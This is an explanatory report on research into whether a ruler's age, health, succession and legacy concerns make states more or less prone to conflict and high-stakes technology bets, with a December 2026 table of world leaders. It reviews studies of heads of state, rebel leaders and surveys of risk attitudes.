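# Leader age, succession and legacy in high-stakes technology decisions

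## How a ruler's age, health and successor could affect risky decisions

Some political scientists study how much a leader's traits change what a state does. Age is among the easiest of these traits to measure. An older leader may be in failing health, has fewer years left to live, and faces the question of who takes over. These factors matter most when one person has the final say on a decision the country cannot reverse, such as starting a war, building nuclear weapons or racing towards AI more capable than people. In December 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China are 80, 74 and 73.

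Researchers disagree about whether older leaders are more or less prone to conflict. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (Horowitz, McDermott and Stam, 2005) found that older leaders generally start more military disputes, but that the pattern reverses in one-man dictatorships. *Leader age and international conflict* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2024) found that democracies fight less after an older candidate narrowly beats a younger one. Part of the difficulty is that "age" stands for several things, which can have opposite effects.

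### Who can stop the ruler

A ruler's age can affect risky decisions only to the extent that the ruler controls them. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) classifies 280 dictatorships from 1946 to 2010 by who controlled policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. In a personalist regime, such as Libya under Muammar Gaddafi, the leader controls all three, and no party or army can overrule him. Under institutionalized rule, as in the United States, courts, parties, legislatures or fixed procedures can check or replace the leader. A dictatorship can also be institutionalized if its ruling party is strong enough to remove the leader.

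Dynastic succession is the passing of supreme power to a member of the ruler's family, as in Saudi Arabia. The term does not specify who can check that power. North Korea, a republic in name, is both dynastic and personalist.

How much a ruler personally stands to lose varies with the type of regime. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 percent of ousted personalist rulers were exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with 37 percent in dominant-party regimes. Personalist regimes also tend to fall when their leader does. In monarchies, about 5 percent of rulers lose the throne in a given year, excluding natural deaths, but only about 2 percent of monarchies collapse. So an ageing personalist ruler often has no safe way to retire, and he has less reason than a king to expect that his friends will still be in charge after he is gone.

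A high-stakes technology bet is a state's commitment to a technology whose success or failure could affect the survival of the regime, the country or humanity. North Korea's nuclear programme qualifies because the Kim family has staked its rule on it. A state effort to build AI that surpasses people would also qualify, because its makers could lose control of it. An expensive new city or railway would not qualify, even if the ruler wanted it as his legacy.

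### Five routes from age to risk

Risk here means a wide spread of possible outcomes, some of them disastrous. Age could change how much risk a ruler accepts because his taste for it changes, because he has less time left, because his body or mind is failing, because his succession is unsettled, or because he wants to leave a legacy. Each of these can make him either more or less cautious.

Most of the evidence suggests that the taste for risk declines with age. People, especially men, grow less aggressive over adult life. Bertoli and colleagues cite research showing that crime falls steeply after late adolescence and keeps falling as people in their forties and fifties reach their sixties and seventies. Their historical example is the Austrian emperor Franz Joseph, who at 23 broke with Russia during the Crimean War against the advice of the 80-year-old Prince Metternich. But this research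 mostly concerns ordinary people, and the sharpest drop comes at ages when almost no one governs a country. Rulers are also unusual, and one who rose to power through a series of successful gambles may trust his luck more in old age than he did at 40.

A shorter time horizon can make a ruler more or less willing to take a risk, depending on when the good and bad results would arrive. The time horizon is how far ahead he counts consequences as his own concern, and the mortality hazard, the chance of dying in a given year, gives a rough measure of it. At a steady hazard of 2 percent, a ruler has about an 82 percent chance of being alive in ten years. At 10 percent, the chance is about 35 percent. If he cares only about what he will live to see, he should multiply the value of any harm or gain ten years away by his chance of being alive then. A project that requires sacrifices now for later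 benefits therefore becomes less attractive, while a gamble with a quick reward and delayed harm becomes more attractive.

Studies have linked short time horizons to both conflict and compromise. Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2013), in *War and the Reelection Motive*, studied 48 democracies with term limits and found that leaders in their final term start more conflicts than leaders who can run again. Final-term leaders have little time left in office whatever their age, and voters can no longer punish them. Silverman, Acosta and Huang (2023), in *Rebel Leader Age and the Outcomes of Civil Wars*, studied rebel leaders active between 1980 and 2011 and found that young ones were the most likely to be defeated, middle-aged ones to win and elderly ones to reach a negotiated settlement. One reason they offer is that an old rebel is unlikely to win soon, so he accepts what he can get while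 he is alive. This is a reasonable argument for rebels, who are usually the weaker side, but it may not apply to a head of state, whose missiles and treasury provide quick options that a guerrilla commander lacks.

"Nothing to lose" can also refer to office instead of life. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, show how in a formal model. Suppose a leader's standing with supporters varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and he keeps power if it ends up above zero. A dispute with another state adds a second source of luck, just as variable, and leaves the average unchanged. The chance of keeping power is then

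Φ(*m* / √(σ² + γ²)),

where *m* is his average standing, σ and γ are the standard deviations without the dispute and from the dispute itself, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A secure leader, with *m* at +1, sees his chance fall from 84 to 76 percent if he picks the fight. A leader in trouble, with *m* at −1, sees it rise from 16 to 24 percent. Political scientists call the second case gambling for resurrection. An old ruler whose supporters are loyal belongs with the first leader. One whose courtiers have noticed that he is ill, and have begun to look elsewhere, may belong with the second.

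Physical or mental decline can make a ruler misread a threat or lose control of subordinates who then act in his name, but it can also leave him too tired to start anything. Foreign governments also respond to signs of decline. *More than a Number* (Byun and Carson, 2023) uses declassified American records on Syngman Rhee of South Korea and on Mao Zedong and Zhou Enlai of China. When a leader seemed senile in a face-to-face meeting, American officials judged him harshly, and such judgements influenced whether Washington dealt with a leader or tried to go around him. Sometimes a leader reputed to be senile turned out to be alert. A ruler's decline can therefore affect events through other governments' beliefs about it, which may be wrong.

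When nobody knows who will succeed a ruler, the people around him start making plans of their own. He may want a victory or a weapon to hold them together, or to protect the relative he means to install. He may also avoid any war that would make a general popular. Naming an heir steadies the regime but gives the heir the power and motive to replace him, which is known as the crown-prince problem. Yang (2026) sees this problem in China in an opinion essay, *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum*. Chinese state media announced on 24 November 2026 that Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary, whom some observers saw as a possible successor to Xi, was under investigation.

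Autocrats may be less likely to enter international conflicts near the end of a long rule. Bak (2020), in *Autocratic political cycle and international conflict*, divides an autocrat's rule into an early power struggle, a period of consolidation and a late period in which power shifts towards the next ruler. According to Valenzuela Correa and Smith's summary, Bak argues that conflict is most likely during consolidation. A ruler busy managing his succession might have little attention left for foreign ventures.

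The legacy motive is the wish to leave something that outlasts one's life or term and is credited to oneself. Silverman and colleagues connect it with the psychologist Erik Erikson's idea of "generativity", a concern in later life with what one passes on. In the elderly rebels they discuss, it favours compromise, because a modest settlement is better than dying with nothing to show. A head of state has more possible legacies, including a peace treaty, a conquered province or a crash programme in a new technology. How the motive affects him probably depends largely on what he has already achieved. A ruler sure of his place in history could lose it by gambling, so he has a reason for caution that a ruler who feels he has fallen short lacks. A younger leader can feel the motive too, for example a 50-year-old president in a final term. The motive is also too easy to attribute, since almost any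 large project fits it.

### Age and years in office

A ruler's age and time in office rise together, so researchers cannot separate their effects by studying him alone. They must compare rulers who took power at different ages. The distinction matters because long rule changes a ruler's position even if he himself stays the same.

Valenzuela Correa and Smith tested their model on 178 countries between 1840 and 2014. They counted militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. New autocrats and new democratic leaders start these disputes at about the same rate, but over their time in office autocrats start more and democratic leaders fewer. The proposed explanation is that a new autocrat does not yet know which backers he can trust, so he gradually replaces those he distrusts. Those who remain expect to keep their privileges,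 which gives them good reason to stand by him even after a defeat. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 after a decade in power, lost the war and stayed in office. An observer might therefore blame a dictator's age for risks he takes because his backers have become more loyal.

However, the main statistical model has no variable for the leader's age, so ageing could account for some of the effect attributed to tenure. A selection effect may also make the pattern misleading, because dictators who survive for ten years may have been different sorts of people from the start.

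The United States fits the democratic half of the pattern. Potter (2007), in *Leadership Experience and American Foreign Policy Crises*, found that the country becomes less likely to enter an international crisis as a presidential administration gains experience. Earlier global research had found that the leader's age mattered and experience did not. Potter attributes the difference to what each study counts, since his covers "international crises" and the earlier work covers "militarized interstate disputes". Neither result should therefore be treated as a general law about old or experienced leaders.

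### The rulers in December 2026

Of the nine men in the table, Trump, Xi, Putin, Modi and Kim control nuclear weapons. Iran has a nuclear programme but no known weapon, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are putting state money into AI.

| Ruler | Age | Time in power | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, United States | 80 | Almost 2 years, after 4 in 2017–2021 | The vice-president, by law, if he dies or resigns |
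| Xi Jinping, China | 73 | 14 years | None known |
| Vladimir Putin, Russia | 74 | 27 years, as president or prime minister | None known |
| Narendra Modi, India | 76 | 12 years | None known; his party would choose |
| King Salman, Saudi Arabia | 90 | Almost 12 years | Mohammed bin Salman, his son |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 41 | 9 years as crown prince, 4 as prime minister | None known |
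| Mohamed bin Zayed, United Arab Emirates | 65 | 4 years as president | His son Khaled in Abu Dhabi; the emirates' rulers elect the federal president |
| Kim Jong Un, North Korea | About 42 | Almost 15 years | None officially announced |
| Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran | 57 | 9 months | None known; a clerical assembly would choose |

The ages are calculated from the birth dates usually given for each man, and Kim's is the least certain. Recent reporting supports the entries for China, Saudi Arabia and Iran. Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026), an agency report from Beijing, describes Xi as preparing for a fourth term without an heir. Kommersant's *Власти Ирана объяснили, почему Хаменеи не появляется на публике* (2026) dates Khamenei's appointment to March, after American and Israeli strikes killed his father.

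An older leader has not necessarily held power longer. Trump is nearly twice Kim's age but has spent less than half as long in power. They also govern under very different constraints, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of age.

In Saudi Arabia, King Salman still issues the royal orders, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *Royal Order Approves 3-Month Wage Support for Saudis in Eligible Establishments* (2026) reports that he issued one on 24 November on a submission from the crown prince. The crown prince also chairs the cabinet, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026). His age is therefore probably more relevant to explaining Saudi policy than that of the 90-year-old king.

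### What a case has to show

Rulers seldom record that they took a risk because they were dying. A historical case can support a claim about age only if four questions have reasonable answers.

1. What did the ruler decide? A dated order, a budget or a refusal to sign a treaty counts for more than a speech about national greatness. The decision also has to be his, and not something that officials settled and brought to him for a signature.

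2. What did he know of his own condition? A hidden illness can damage a ruler's judgement whether or not he knows about it. It cannot make him hurry unless he believes that his time is short. In Iran even the basic facts are obscure. Khamenei has not appeared in public since his appointment, and the foreign minister, who insists that he is in full control, admitted in December that they had yet to meet in person, Kommersant reported.

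3. Who could have stopped him? If a cabinet, party or legislature had to agree and did so willingly, one man's age explains less, unless the others were as old as he was. If they objected and he went ahead anyway, his personal motives deserve more weight.

4. What else explains it? A foreign threat, a rival's weapons programme or a shortage of money may be enough. It helps to know what younger colleagues wanted at the time, and what the ruler himself wanted when he was younger. If he held the same ambition at 45, age did not create it, though it may still explain why he acted when he did.

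## Do older leaders start more conflicts? Two statistical studies that disagree

A single historical case cannot show whether a leader's age usually matters, because every leader faces different enemies at a different time. Political scientists have therefore compared large numbers of leaders, but the two main studies disagree about democracies. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, by Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam, found more disputes under older leaders. Bertoli and colleagues found less conflict after voters narrowly chose the older candidate. Both findings can be right for their own data, because the first study compared leaders in whatever circumstances they governed, while the second looked for cases in which the circumstances were alike.

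### Older leaders and disputes, 1875–2002

Horowitz and colleagues examined more than 100,000 "dyads", or pairs of states, between 1875 and 2002. Two hundred states make only 19,900 pairs, so the total must include many of the same pairs at different dates. For each pair, they compared the leaders' ages and regime types with two outcomes. The first was initiation, in which one state started a militarized dispute with the other. The second was escalation, in which a dispute became more serious, for example by moving from a threat to the use of force.

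Pairs are a natural unit because a dispute needs two sides, and most pairs of states have little reason or ability to fight. But the large total overstates how much evidence there is about age, because a leader is counted once for every foreign state he could have quarrelled with, and his age at any given time is the same in all of those pairs. The dataset that Valenzuela Correa and Smith used for 1840 to 2014 contains 3,206 leaders, so the evidence on age comes from perhaps a few thousand people.

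Leaders generally became more likely to initiate and escalate conflicts as they got older. The effect was largest in "intermediate" regimes, which fall between democracy and full autocracy. It was also present in democracies, but it reversed in personalist regimes.

The reversal could mean two things, because Horowitz and colleagues describe the risk under personalist rulers as declining "in comparison to other types of regimes". Suppose the risk of a dispute is 2 percent under any 45-year-old leader and, in most regimes, 3 percent under a 75-year-old. If the risk under a 75-year-old personalist ruler is 1.5 percent, old dictators are safer than young ones. If it is 2.2 percent, they are slightly more dangerous than young ones, and the risk has declined only relative to other regimes. The word "reverses" fits the first reading better. On either reading, the study does not support a general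 fear that dictators become much more warlike as they age.

Horowitz and colleagues explain the main result by arguing that older leaders have shorter time horizons, try to build their legacies faster and so have to accept riskier choices (quoted in Calin and Prins, 2015, *The Sources of Presidential Foreign Policy Decision Making*). This is plausible for a president who wants to settle an old territorial claim before he leaves office. But it fits the regime pattern poorly, because the effect of haste should be strongest where nobody can stop the leader, and that is where the effect of age reverses. One could reply that a personalist ruler has usually had decades to build his legacy and feels less hurried. He also has a great deal to lose if a war goes badly, but so does a young dictator, so this cannot explain a difference between the two.

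### How voters could make older leaders look dangerous

Leaders do not come to power at random. Bertoli and colleagues point out that a democratic public may prefer an older leader when it expects a conflict. Older leaders would then preside over more disputes because the threat of conflict had brought them to office. Georges Clemenceau, for example, became prime minister of France in November 1917 at the age of 76, succeeding a man of 53. The First World War was already in its fourth year, so anyone who inferred from the data that Clemenceau's age led to the fighting would have the order of events backwards.

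Some experiments suggest that voters do behave this way. In *The General Age of Leadership*, Spisak (2012) found that people preferred leaders with older-looking faces during a conflict between groups. People also changed which American presidential candidate they chose when the candidates' pictures were altered to look older or younger. Real voters know much more about a candidate than what his face looks like, so the experiments are better evidence of the direction of the preference than of its strength.

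A made-up example shows how much this preference could distort a comparison. Suppose a researcher studies 50 dangerous country-years and 50 safe ones. Under a younger leader, the chance of a dispute is 20 percent in a dangerous year and 5 percent in a safe one. An older leader cuts each risk by a fifth, to 16 and 4 percent. Voters choose the older candidate for 70 percent of the dangerous years and 30 percent of the safe ones.

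| | Older leaders | Younger leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous years governed | 35 | 15 |
| Risk in a dangerous year | 16% | 20% |
| Safe years governed | 15 | 35 |
| Risk in a safe year | 4% | 5% |
| Expected disputes in 50 years | 6.2 | 4.75 |
| Overall dispute rate | 12.4% | 9.5% |

Older leaders have the higher dispute rate even though age lowered each one's risk of a dispute. If voters had ignored age, the rates would have been 10 percent for older leaders and 12.5 percent for younger ones. Voters' preference for older candidates in dangerous years does not need to be strong to hide the benefit of age. The two groups have equal dispute rates if voters choose the older candidate in about 59 percent of dangerous years and 41 percent of safe ones, and any stronger preference makes older leaders look worse.

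Comparing leaders within each row would solve the problem if researchers could tell the dangerous years from the safe ones. They can control only for the danger they can measure, using military strength, past disputes and the number of hostile neighbours. But voters and party leaders also respond to things that no dataset records well, such as rumours of a coup next door or the tone of a foreign leader's speeches.

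This explanation does not fit all the 2005 results either. If worried voters alone explained the link between age and conflict, it should be strongest in democracies, where voters have the most say, and not in intermediate regimes. Party elites or generals might also turn to an experienced older man in a crisis, which would extend the argument beyond democracies. Selection could therefore account for the result, but nobody has shown that it does.

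### How a close election helps

Ideally, a researcher would observe the same country at the same moment under two leaders of different ages. Bertoli and colleagues mention an ancient case that loosely resembles this. When Athens debated an attack on Syracuse, the young Alcibiades supported it and the older Nicias opposed it. Athens could follow only one policy, so nobody can know what would have happened under the other.

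Regression discontinuity approximates the missing comparison by looking at cases just above and just below a cut-off. In an election, the cut-off is a tie between the two candidates.

1. Collect elections in which one of the two leading candidates was much older than the other.

2. For each election, subtract the younger candidate's share of the vote from the older candidate's. Call the difference *x*. It is positive if the older candidate won and negative if the younger one did.

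3. Record how much conflict the country took part in afterwards. Call this *y*.

4. Plot *y* against *x*. Fit one line to the elections just to the left of zero and another to those just to the right.

5. Measure the gap between the two lines where they meet zero. This gap is the estimated effect of electing the older candidate.

In symbols, the effect is

τ = lim<sub>x↓0</sub> E[*y* | *x*] − lim<sub>x↑0</sub> E[*y* | *x*].

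The first term is the average amount of conflict after the older candidate narrowly wins, and the second is the average after he narrowly loses. A negative τ means older leaders lead to less conflict.

The method relies on luck in close elections. A landslide for the older candidate might reflect a war scare, but heavy rain in one region can decide an election with a margin of a few hundred votes. Countries where the older candidate barely won should therefore be about as threatened, on average, as countries where he barely lost. Researchers can partly check this by comparing how much conflict the two groups had before the election. If the groups already differed, something other than luck may have influenced which countries elected the older candidate.

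In the example above, suppose that 20 of the 100 cases followed very close elections, 12 of them in dangerous times and 8 in safe ones. By chance, each age group would get about 6 dangerous years and 4 safe ones. The older leaders would then have a dispute rate of 11.2 percent and the younger ones 14 percent. The older leaders' rate is exactly a fifth lower, which matches the true effect. Dangerous years are over-represented among the close elections, but this doesn't distort the comparison because it is equally true of both age groups.

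Bertoli and colleagues applied the method to close elections for national leader between candidates far apart in age. Countries were much less likely to engage in military conflict when the older candidate barely won. The researchers argue that their sample is fairly representative of democracies, so the result should not be limited to countries with unusually close elections.

The estimated effect was much larger in presidential democracies when the president's party also controlled the legislature, possibly because such a president has more influence over foreign policy. This result supports the idea that a leader's age matters more when fewer people can stop him. The effect was also larger in more consolidated democracies. The researchers suggest that leaders there are more politically secure, so their personal traits matter more.

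These two results are a weak guide to how age affects dictators, because consolidated democracies are the regimes least like a dictatorship. Dictators are freer than any president, but it doesn't follow that age calms them even more. A personalist ruler who loses power may go to prison, a risk that a secure president who loses an election does not face.

### Luck, parties and experience

A regression-discontinuity result can pass the usual statistical tests and still be wrong. The statistics blog post *No, I don’t believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that* (2020) discusses an article claiming that winning a close election makes American governors live five to ten years longer. The result was statistically significant, and the article described it as robust. The post rejects the claim and lists common sense as the first reason.

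Small samples are a particular danger, because only a large estimate can then reach significance. In the example, the true difference when voters ignore age is 2.5 percentage points. Suppose a researcher has 50 narrow wins by older candidates and 50 by younger ones, and checks whether a dispute followed within a year. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate, is

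√(0.10 × 0.90 / 50 + 0.125 × 0.875 / 50) ≈ 0.063,

or 6.3 percentage points. An estimate would have to reach about 12 points to be significant, which is five times the true effect. About one significant result in seven would even have the wrong sign. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the true effect, the researcher would need about 2,500 narrow wins on each side. Following each country for a whole term would lower that number, but it would still be in the hundreds.

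Close national elections between candidates of very different ages are fairly uncommon. The large effect Bertoli and colleagues report could mean that age matters far more than in the example, or that a modest effect happened to look large in the available elections. The direction of their result is more believable than its size, partly because other research has found that aggression declines with age. The differences between types of democracy are less certain because each rests on only part of the sample.

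A second difficulty is that older and younger candidates may differ in many ways besides age, and voters elect all of those traits together. Luck can decide which candidate wins, but it does not decide how old each candidate is. The same problem affects close-election research on other traits, such as the many studies of party and gender that *Seeing Like a District* lists.

Differences in party could distort the estimated effect of age. In *Is There a War Party?*, Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2019) applied the same method to close presidential elections and found that countries became more aggressive after electing right-wing candidates. Countries also became much more likely to start disputes after electing a candidate from a challenger party, especially in the new leader's first year. If younger candidates more often come from challenger parties, some of the apparent effect of youth could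 come from changing the party in power. But the calming effect of age would be larger than it looks if older candidates are more often right-wing.

Experience is another. Calin and Prins studied American presidents from 1918 to 2001 and sorted them into those who had held no executive office before, those who had held a state one such as governor, and those who had held a federal one such as vice-president. Presidents with more executive experience were less likely to start disputes, to become targets or to be involved in disputes at all. Previous experience explained more of the variation than age or time in office did. Age is a poor stand-in for experience. John F. Kennedy took office at 43 after 14 years in Congress but had never run a government. Bill Clinton was only a few years older when he took office, and he had been governor of Arkansas for 12 years. But the study covers one country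 and fewer than 20 presidents, so a few of them could shape the result.

*The Experiences That Matter I* (2015), a chapter of Horowitz, Stam and Cali Ellis's book *Why Leaders Fight*, considers age alongside military service, a past as a rebel and education. It found that leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were among the most prone to conflict, and that education made no difference. Age is hard to separate from military service because it determines which wars a person could have fought in. A European leader aged 65 in 1960 had been of fighting age in the First World War, while one aged 40 had been of fighting age in the Second. An apparent effect of ageing at any one date may therefore be an effect of generation. The 2005 study's long period helps here, since people who were 65 in 1890, 1940 and 1990 had very different youths.

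### Older leaders as targets

Leaders can also be drawn into disputes that others start. During the 2008 American election campaign, Joe Biden predicted that foreign leaders would test Barack Obama early in his presidency. In 2010 the political scientists Daehee Bak and Glenn Palmer examined whether young and inexperienced leaders are more likely to become targets. According to Calin and Prins, Bak and Palmer found that the risk was on average 26 percent higher for a 70-year-old leader than for a 40-year-old, with other variables held at their averages. This is a relative difference, so if a 40-year-old had a 2 percent chance of becoming a target, a 70-year-old's would be about 2.5 percent.

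A 40-year-old leader was about 41 percent more likely to become a target after six years in office than after one month, while a 75-year-old was about 6 percent less likely. Biden's prediction therefore fits old leaders slightly better than young ones, because an old leader's risk is higher at the start than later on.

Bak and Palmer thought that a leader's age in itself should matter little to a foreign government. A state that makes a threat wants the other side to give in, so it looks for a leader who seems likely to. An old leader may look tired or distracted by his succession. That impression can be wrong, as Byun and Carson found in American assessments of elderly Asian leaders. Selection may again be part of the explanation. If countries choose older leaders because they expect trouble from abroad, those leaders will be targeted more often even if their age doesn't influence their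 enemies.

These results affect how to read the two main studies, because a count of all the conflicts a country takes part in reflects its rivals' choices as well as its leader's. An older president could be less willing than a younger one to start a conflict and still face more of them. Counting only the conflicts a leader starts is therefore the better way to measure whether age changes his appetite for risk, though datasets can differ from historians' accounts of who started a dispute.

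### What happens when rebel leaders grow old

Silverman and colleagues studied how wars end instead of how they begin. Their database covers 425 top leaders of rebel organizations, all but one of them men. The table shows the share of years in which a rebel campaign ended in each way, by the leader's age. The figures are small because fighting continued in 86.5 percent of the years, and some campaigns faded away without a settlement or a victory.

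| Leader's age | Ended in a peace agreement | Ended in defeat by the government | Ended in victory for the rebels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 and under | 1.6% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| 36–64 | 3.7% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 65 and over | 5.4% | 2.4% | 0.7% |

The researchers then fitted a statistical model that let the effect of age rise and fall over a lifetime. The model accounted for the rebels' strength, their foreign sponsors, the leader's education and military past, and several features of the country and the conflict. The estimated yearly chance of a peace agreement was about 5 percent for younger leaders and above 20 percent for the oldest. The chance of defeat was above 40 percent for the very youngest and fell sharply after that. The estimates for the extreme ages should be treated with caution because few rebel leaders are teenagers or in their eighties. Leaders of 65 and over as a group reached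 agreements in only 5.4 percent of their years, so the simple table is a better guide to the usual size of the differences.

The study addresses some of the objections that apply to research on heads of state. The main pattern held after accounting for the leader's years in charge and the length of the war, so age was probably not just standing in for experience. Rebel groups that elected their leaders did not choose noticeably older or younger ones than other groups did, which makes it less likely that groups picked leaders of a certain age to suit their circumstances. The estimated chance that a group carried out terrorist attacks in a given year was also higher under the youngest leaders, at 60 percent, than under middle-aged and older ones, at about 40 percent.

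Two biographies illustrate the argument. George Washington was 22 when he led colonial troops in an unprovoked attack on a French diplomatic party, which helped start the French and Indian War. In his forties, as commander of the American rebels, he avoided battle for long periods and insisted on the humane treatment of prisoners. Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, spent decades directing an armed struggle that included large terrorist attacks. He signed the first Oslo agreement with Israel in 1993, at 64, the year after he survived a plane crash in the Libyan desert. People close to him said the crash had made him think about his own death. But he had lost Soviet support and had backed Saddam Hussein in the Gulf War, so he had strong reasons to compromise at any age.

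Silverman and colleagues also mention King Hussein of Jordan, who learned that he had cancer in 1992 and signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1994. Hussein later explained that he had feared what might happen without him, and said of the time he had left, "I knew that I had to do everything I could." This is unusually direct evidence that a ruler hurried because of his health. But he hurried to make peace, and he was still in his fifties, so the case concerns illness more than old age.

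The rebel study therefore agrees with Bertoli and colleagues that older leaders tend to be more restrained. It also casts doubt on one step in Horowitz and colleagues' argument, because an old leader who wants a legacy quickly may choose a settlement instead of a war.

### The missing evidence on dictators

The political scientist Nyrup found in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average in democracies has stayed at around 55. This appears to be mainly because medicine keeps dictators alive longer and they have become better at holding on to power, and less because they take power at a later age. In a 2025 conference paper, Nyrup argues that the trend has led to lower growth, more repression and more international conflict.

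Two of Nyrup's methods are meant to make the comparisons fairer. Matching pairs a country under an old dictator with an otherwise similar country under a younger one. Difference-in-differences compares how much two groups of countries changed over the same period, which removes any fixed difference between them. Both improve on comparing all old dictators with all young ones, but matching accounts only for features that researchers can measure, and difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

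If dictators are older partly because they stay in power for longer, as Nyrup argues, an increase in conflict could come from their long rule, which Valenzuela Correa and Smith linked to more disputes. Comparing each dictator with his younger self cannot easily separate the effects of age and time in power. In *No Country for Old Men*, Jong-A-Pin and Mierau made this kind of comparison to study economic growth and found that growth falls as a dictator's time horizon shortens. Their result makes it more plausible that an old dictator neglects the future, but it does not show that he is more likely to start a war.

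Differences in how long leaders survive in office can produce the opposite error, making age seem to calm leaders when it does not. Suppose 100 reckless and 100 cautious dictators take power at the same age. Each year, the reckless ones have a 20 percent chance of a dispute and a 10 percent chance of losing power. For the cautious ones, both figures are 5 percent. After 20 years, about 12 reckless and 36 cautious dictators remain in power. Their average yearly risk of a dispute has fallen from 12.5 to about 9 percent, although none has become more careful. This could help explain the reversal that Horowitz and colleagues found in personalist regimes.

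Other people's reactions could also contribute to it. Magni Berton and Panel, in *Alternation through Death*, studied 160 countries from 1960 to 2008 and found that violent rebellion was less likely under older dictators. Age had no such effect in democracies. Their explanation is that opponents of an old dictator can wait for him to die. Foreign rivals might also prefer to wait, which would give him fewer quarrels to respond to. But Bak and Palmer found that older leaders in general are more likely to become targets, so rivals do not always wait.

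Young dictators are often new to power, and how they gained it may matter as much as their age. An article from Binghamton University describes research that distinguishes between dictators who overthrow their predecessors and "authoritarian heirs". Those who overthrow a predecessor are usually busy eliminating rivals at home, while heirs inherit a more secure regime and are more likely to look abroad and to face international challenges. If a study compares old rulers with the young men who replace them, what looks like an effect of youth could be an effect of orderly inheritance.

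The two main studies would largely agree if age makes leaders more cautious but worried voters hide the effect in democracies by choosing older leaders in dangerous times. Personalist rulers do not owe their position to voters, so the calming effect would appear among them, as it seems to in the 2005 results. This reading does not explain the strong opposite pattern in intermediate regimes, and it conflicts with Nyrup's findings unless long rule or another type of dictatorship accounts for them.

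A stronger test on personalist rulers would be hard to design. They do not hold elections they could narrowly lose, so the method of Bertoli and colleagues cannot be applied to them. Deaths from natural causes also happen by chance, but studying them shows what happens when a ruler is replaced, not how he changes as he ages. The results from democracies may not even apply to the oldest elected leaders. Leaders in democracies are about 55 on average, so the "older" candidate in a close election was probably more often in his sixties than close to 80. Nyrup's work covers dictators as a whole, including those whom a party or a royal family can restrain. For personalist rulers, the main evidence is still the correlation from 2005, which suggests that they become less likely to start disputes as they age but cannot establish that age is the cause.

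## Experiments on ageing, thoughts of death and risk-taking

Psychologists and economists have far better data on ordinary people than political scientists have on rulers. They have surveyed the same people for years, offered young and old volunteers the same gambles, and reminded some volunteers of death while asking others to think about something else. If ageing or the thought of death has a general effect on risk-taking, it should appear in this research, though it may not extend to heads of state.

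### How people rate their own appetite for risk

In surveys, people describe themselves as less willing to take risks as they get older. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course*, analysed a German and a Dutch panel, which are surveys repeated with the same people. In the German panel, people rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, giving 120,837 answers between 2004 and 2011. In the Dutch panel, people responded to six statements about investing, such as one about borrowing money for a promising investment, giving 35,173 sets of answers between 1993 and 2011. Both samples stop at age 79.

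Even with panels, the effect of age is hard to isolate. As with leaders, a gap between old and young at one date may come from their generation. If the same people are followed for ten years, a financial crisis in those years could have made everybody more cautious. The effects of age, birth year and calendar year cannot be separated statistically, because any two of them fix the third. Dohmen and colleagues assumed that the calendar year matters mainly through the economy, so they replaced it with that year's economic growth, which can be separated from age because it does not rise steadily.

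With this adjustment, willingness to take risks fell by about 0.023 standard deviations a year. Over ten years, the decline is roughly half the gap in risk-taking between men and women. It was steady until about age 65 and then slowed.

Between ages 45 and 75, willingness to take risks would fall by between 0.46 standard deviations, if the decline stopped completely at 65, and 0.69, if it did not slow at all. If willingness follows a bell curve with the same spread at both ages, a random 75-year-old would still be more willing to take risks than a random 45-year-old about one time in three, so age has an effect but is a poor guide to any one person.

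*Life-Course Trajectories of Risk-Taking Propensity* (Liu, Bagaïni and colleagues, 2023) combined 26 long-running samples covering 187,733 people in 19 countries. Self-reported risk-taking fell with age, both in general and for money, driving, recreation, work and health, although the size of the fall varied a lot between samples.

The decline with age also varies widely between countries. *Propensity for Risk Taking* (Mata, Josef and Hertwig, 2016) used answers from 147,118 people aged 15 to 99 in 77 countries, who rated how much they resembled a person for whom adventure and risk are important. The decline was more than 50% steeper than average in the United States, about 25% steeper in China and Iran, and slightly shallower in Russia. In India it was a fifth of the average, and in Nigeria there was almost no decline.

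The decline in risk-taking with age was usually flatter in countries with more hardship, which the researchers measured with murder rates, infant mortality, inequality and similar figures. They explain this by arguing that people must keep competing later in life where resources are scarce. The same may apply to a dictator who expects prison or death if he loses power, since he too must keep competing, but this is a guess. Hardship is also not the whole explanation, because Japan is rich and safe and still has a flat curve. In addition, these surveys do not separate the effects of age from those of generation.

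In the same study, Mata, Josef and Hertwig found that people did not become bolder again in very old age. One version of evolutionary theory predicts that they would, since they have few years left to protect. The researchers mention that older people may help their children and grandchildren instead of taking risks for their own benefit.

Other evidence counts against a simple link between fewer remaining years and recklessness. When Dohmen and colleagues controlled for how often people in a separate German survey thought about the future one, five and ten years ahead, the effect of age on risk-taking hardly changed. They found that people gave the future less weight after about 60, but more than 70 percent of their main samples were younger than that. *Age, income and the discounting of delayed monetary losses* (2025) covers 594 adults aged 20 to 80, who weighed losses of up to $30,000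 delayed by between one month and ten years. Older people discounted these losses less steeply. For example, a person who treats losing $30,000 in ten years as equal to losing $20,000 today discounts the loss less than one who treats it as equal to losing $10,000 today. The older participants were therefore more concerned about distant harm, even though they were less likely to live to experience it.

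### Gambles in the laboratory

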